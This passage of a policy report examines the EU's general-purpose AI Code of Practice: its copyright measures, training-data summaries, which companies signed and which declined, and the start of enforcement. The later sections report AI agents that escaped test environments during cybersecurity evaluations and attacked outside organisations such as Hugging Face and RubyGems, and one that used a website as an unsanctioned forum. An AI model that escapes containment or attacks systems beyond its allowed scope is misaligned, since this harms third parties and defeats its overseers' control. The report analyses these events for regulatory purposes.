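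Two smaller changes also help providers. Signatories no longer have to follow every future version of the robots.txt standard, only those that the standards body shows to be workable. The code now encourages search engine providers to avoid directly harming the indexing of content, whereas the third draft referred more broadly to how easily people could find it.

The final measure on infringing output is stricter than the third draft in one way and looser in another. The third draft required reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising so much protected material that it repeatedly infringed copyright. COMMUNIA reports that the Chair had doubts about this requirement because "memorisation" is a technical term without a legal definition. The final measure covers infringing output even if it is not repeated, but it lets a company leave memorised text in the model and filter it from the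 output. COMMUNIA had opposed such filters in earlier drafts because of the risk to users' fundamental rights.

### Objections from both sides

The trade association CCIA Europe said on 10 July that the copyright section "has worsened". It argued that the complaint-handling mechanisms, the requirements for search engines and the "vague processes" for developing new opt-outs went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty.

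CCIA is right that two of the three provisions it objected to had become stricter. The third draft required companies to provide a way to submit complaints but not to act on them, and it asked only for "best efforts" to respect rights reservations made by means other than robots.txt. CCIA's objection to the search engine provision is weaker, because that provision was and still is an encouragement rather than a requirement.

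The Code's rules on opt-outs clearly fall within the Act's scope, because the Act expressly requires a policy for identifying and respecting rights reservations. The complaints procedure is less clearly within scope because the Act does not mention one, although outsiders would find it hard to rely on a policy without it.

CCIA's point about vagueness is fair, because in July 2025 a company could not know which new methods would win general agreement. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* criticised the same clause from copyright holders' perspective. They get no help from the Code if they use a method that lacks general agreement. COMMUNIA, which welcomed the wider commitment in the final text, reported that the Chair had earlier defended requiring only robots.txt as the only international standard available.

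Copyright holders had set out their demands in March, in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*. They said that having no code would be better than accepting that draft. The final text met several of their objections at least partly:

| Objection in March | Final text |
|---|---|
| Companies need only make "reasonable efforts" to avoid pirate sites | A firm commitment, but only for sites the authorities have recognised |
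| Only robots.txt is binding | Other methods are binding too, under the conditions above |
| Companies need not disclose how they respect reservations | They must publish information on this |
| Companies need not resolve complaints | They must act on them within a reasonable time |
| Checks on third-party datasets are too weak | No checks |

COMMUNIA wrote that the final version of the code dropped "all public disclosure commitments". That is true of the copyright policy, which signatories can keep private, but they still commit to publishing information about their crawlers.

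The changes did not satisfy the copyright holders. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published on 30 July, has 40 signatories, including organisations of authors, journalists, publishers, musicians, record companies and film producers. They rejected the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for training summaries. In their view, these documents provided neither "meaningful protection" of intellectual property nor enough transparency about most of the works used for training. They said the Commission had largely ignored the people Article 53 was meant to help, and that only AI companies benefited. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package and called on Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

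The July statement does not say which clauses of the Code should change. Its claim that the Commission had largely ignored copyright holders' feedback seems too strong for the copyright chapter, given the changes since March. But the copyright holders had a good case on third-party data, where their objection led to no improvement. The final text correctly states that copyright law still applies to such data, but a publisher can't enforce its rights until it finds out that its articles are in the dataset.

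### The separate summary of training content

The public summary of training content that Article 53 requires is supposed to help with this. It is a legal duty outside the Code, so it applies to companies whether or not they have signed the Code. The Commission published the compulsory template for the summary on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code.

The template covers the provider and model, the data sources, and how the company processed the data. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, the summary must address every stage of training. It must list the crawlers used and when they collected data, and summarise the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped, with lighter rules for small companies. It must also describe what the company did to respect opt-outs.

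A large news site might therefore find its domain in the summary. If it had barred the company's crawler throughout the collection period, it would have good grounds to complain. A small local newspaper would be less likely to appear, and neither publisher would learn which of its articles the company had used.

This falls well short of what the copyright holders wanted. Virkkunen called the template "another important step towards trustworthy and transparent AI", according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. The Act's recitals offer a better defence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes them as calling for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed and that takes trade secrets into account. A list of every work would go beyond that, though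 the recitals also say that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. None came from the major providers, although many of them had released updated models.

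More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It estimated that about 20 models still lacked one, excluding older models with a 2027 deadline. The lab later raised its count to 80 in *GPAI Training Transparency*, but still found problems with vague and incomplete information and with access to the summaries.

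## Which companies signed, which declined, and what followed

The Commission invited providers to sign the Code on 17 July 2025, a week after publishing it. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), someone authorised to bind the company had to sign the form, and the AI Office would publish the names on 1 August. Most of the large American and European developers signed. Meta refused, xAI accepted only one chapter, and the large Chinese developers did not sign.

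### The companies that signed

Mistral and OpenAI committed to signing before the invitation went out. Mistral had joined the open letter of 3 July asking for a two-year pause, so it was apparently willing to accept the Code even though it disliked the timetable. OpenAI announced on 11 July that it intended to sign, provided the AI Board approved the text unchanged. It presented the decision as part of its plans to expand in Europe, and complained that regulation had received too much of the attention there.

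Anthropic followed on 21 July. It said that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and pointed out that its existing Responsible Scaling Policy was similar to the Framework. Its main reservation was that the rules would have to stay flexible because the technology changes quickly.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. Microsoft was on the list of signatories two weeks later.

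Google waited until 30 July to commit to the Code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final Code improved on earlier versions, but that the Code and the Act could still slow down AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google still signed all three chapters, including the one on copyright. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company likes the Code. The company may only prefer following the Code to designing its own way of complying and defending it to the AI Office.

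### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter it agreed with. It announced on 31 July that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but it called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach. It still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* points out.

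Meta declined to sign any part of the Code on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its global policy chief, wrote on LinkedIn that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited the European companies' letter and said this overreach would hold back advanced models in Europe and hurt European businesses that wanted to build on them.

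Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so his argument is hard to assess. The Code contains many details that the Act lacks, such as a complaints procedure for copyright holders. But it has to be more specific than the Act's broad duties to explain how to meet them, so the extra detail does not prove that the Code goes too far. His point about uncertainty seems weaker. Some of the Code's wording is vague, but without the Code, Meta has to work out for itself what Articles 53 and 55 require, and may not learn whether the AI Office agrees until the Office examines its models.

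Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, replied that the Act would bind every provider from 2 August, whether or not it had signed. A company that did not sign would have to demonstrate compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny. Under the Commission's guidelines, published the same day as Kaplan's post, a non-signatory could, for example, compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The AI Office can therefore still use the Code to assess Meta. Non-signatories could also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying.

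Meta's position does not appear to have changed. It was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026.

The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were also absent from the list of signatories. Their absence is harder to interpret than Meta's because a company can stay off the list without announcing a decision. These developers have the same legal duties as anyone else if they place general-purpose models on the EU market.

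### Objections from industry and Washington

CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, claimed on 10 July 2025 that signatories would be at a disadvantage compared with non-signatories. The claim has some merit, because a signatory accepts specific procedures and deadlines, while a non-signatory can try to persuade the AI Office that it complies by doing less. In the first year, a non-signatory could do this without risking a fine.

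But CCIA's comparison leaves out the disadvantages of not signing, including the extra scrutiny and the loss of first-year leniency. A company with a large legal department and its own safety procedures may find these acceptable. Signing is probably less burdensome for a smaller company, particularly if its models have no systemic risk and it needs only the two shorter chapters.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April, the US mission to the EU lobbied against the draft Code. American companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI still signed it.

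The US government still opposes international AI rules, which it considers bad for innovation. Virkkunen acknowledged this opposition, according to a Politico report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). President Trump had dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax". Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules and seeking an international agreement.

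### What a signature changes legally

The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, which allowed signatories to cite it when the AI Office asked how they were complying with the AI Act.

The AI Office described a signature as a signal that the company intends to follow the Code, so the company still has to carry out the measures. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for breaking a promise in the Code, though a broken promise may be good evidence of a breach. Meta can lawfully ignore a measure in the Code if it meets the underlying duty in some other way.

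Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. This probably gives signatories more influence than non-signatories have over how the Office interprets unclear passages.

### From 26 names to 21

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, with xAI listed separately. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, and xAI was again listed separately.

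| Change | Names |
|---|---|
| No longer listed | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-invent, Virtuo Turing |
| Added | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |

The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures. None of the eight is a major model developer, so the shorter list covers about as much of the market as the original did. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generation models, is probably the best-known addition.

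The safety chapter concerns only a handful of companies, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of its reach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted it. Meta and the Chinese developers are the important exceptions.

### Enforcement begins

For the first year, the AI Office had duties to supervise but few formal powers. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who can send the AI Office "qualified alerts" about systemic risks. The panel now has 60 members.

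The Commission gained its full powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The detailed procedure followed on 10 August in a regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

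The AI Office has far fewer safety staff than the 100 the Code's drafters wanted. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people just before its enforcement powers began. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and a New York Times article summarised by Uuk gave a similar figure in late September. Axel Voss, a member of Parliament who had criticised the final Code, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

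The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models. Not every provider received a request, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. The questions covered:

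- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

The safety and security chapter covers all of these subjects, so a signatory that had followed it should have had much of the material ready.

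The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Only 21 signatories and xAI were on the list, so some of the companies the Office asked must have been non-signatories.

The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request only if the company also ignores a second, more formal one.

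### AI agents break into outside systems

By the time of the first requests, the AI Office also had a more urgent problem. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a significant security breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model, had escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

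Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test. All three developers have signed the Code, whose safety chapter always requires them to consider four risks, including loss of control and cyber offence.

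OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but not about every incident. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on this (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The company also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

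OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. If that account is right, the events at RubyGems may not have been a serious incident in the legal sense. But the company is the first to judge its own case, and the public learned of these events from outsiders. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI has since introduced an internal framework meant to speed up its reports.

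Even a clearer reporting rule might miss some escapes. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

### Whether the Act covers tests

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information, but she did not name any companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

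The two companies may have a legal defence. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. In his view, its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

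Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also includes a reply from an unnamed Commission official. The official accepted that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but it does not quite match the exemption, which depends on whether the model is on the market and not on where the damage occurs. The Act offers the Commission some better arguments:

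- Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. This would mean little if everything before release were exempt.
- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines this as a planned test outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.
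- The exemption applies only before a model reaches the market. It would therefore be a weak defence for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU when the test took place.

The first argument seems the strongest, though a court could decide that Article 55 applies only once a company releases a model. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories should manage risks during development and internal use, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the exemption covers these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken commitments that the Commission cannot enforce.

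The official's argument is also easier to make against OpenAI than against Anthropic. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission was still asking whether the other breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

The Hugging Face breach happened in July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for what it did before then.

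The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

### The reported investigations

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which suggests the Commission may rely on Article 55 despite the exemption. The sources did not mention an investigation of Google.

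The Commission has not confirmed the plan. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both companies. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach, and either company could respond to preliminary findings before any fine.
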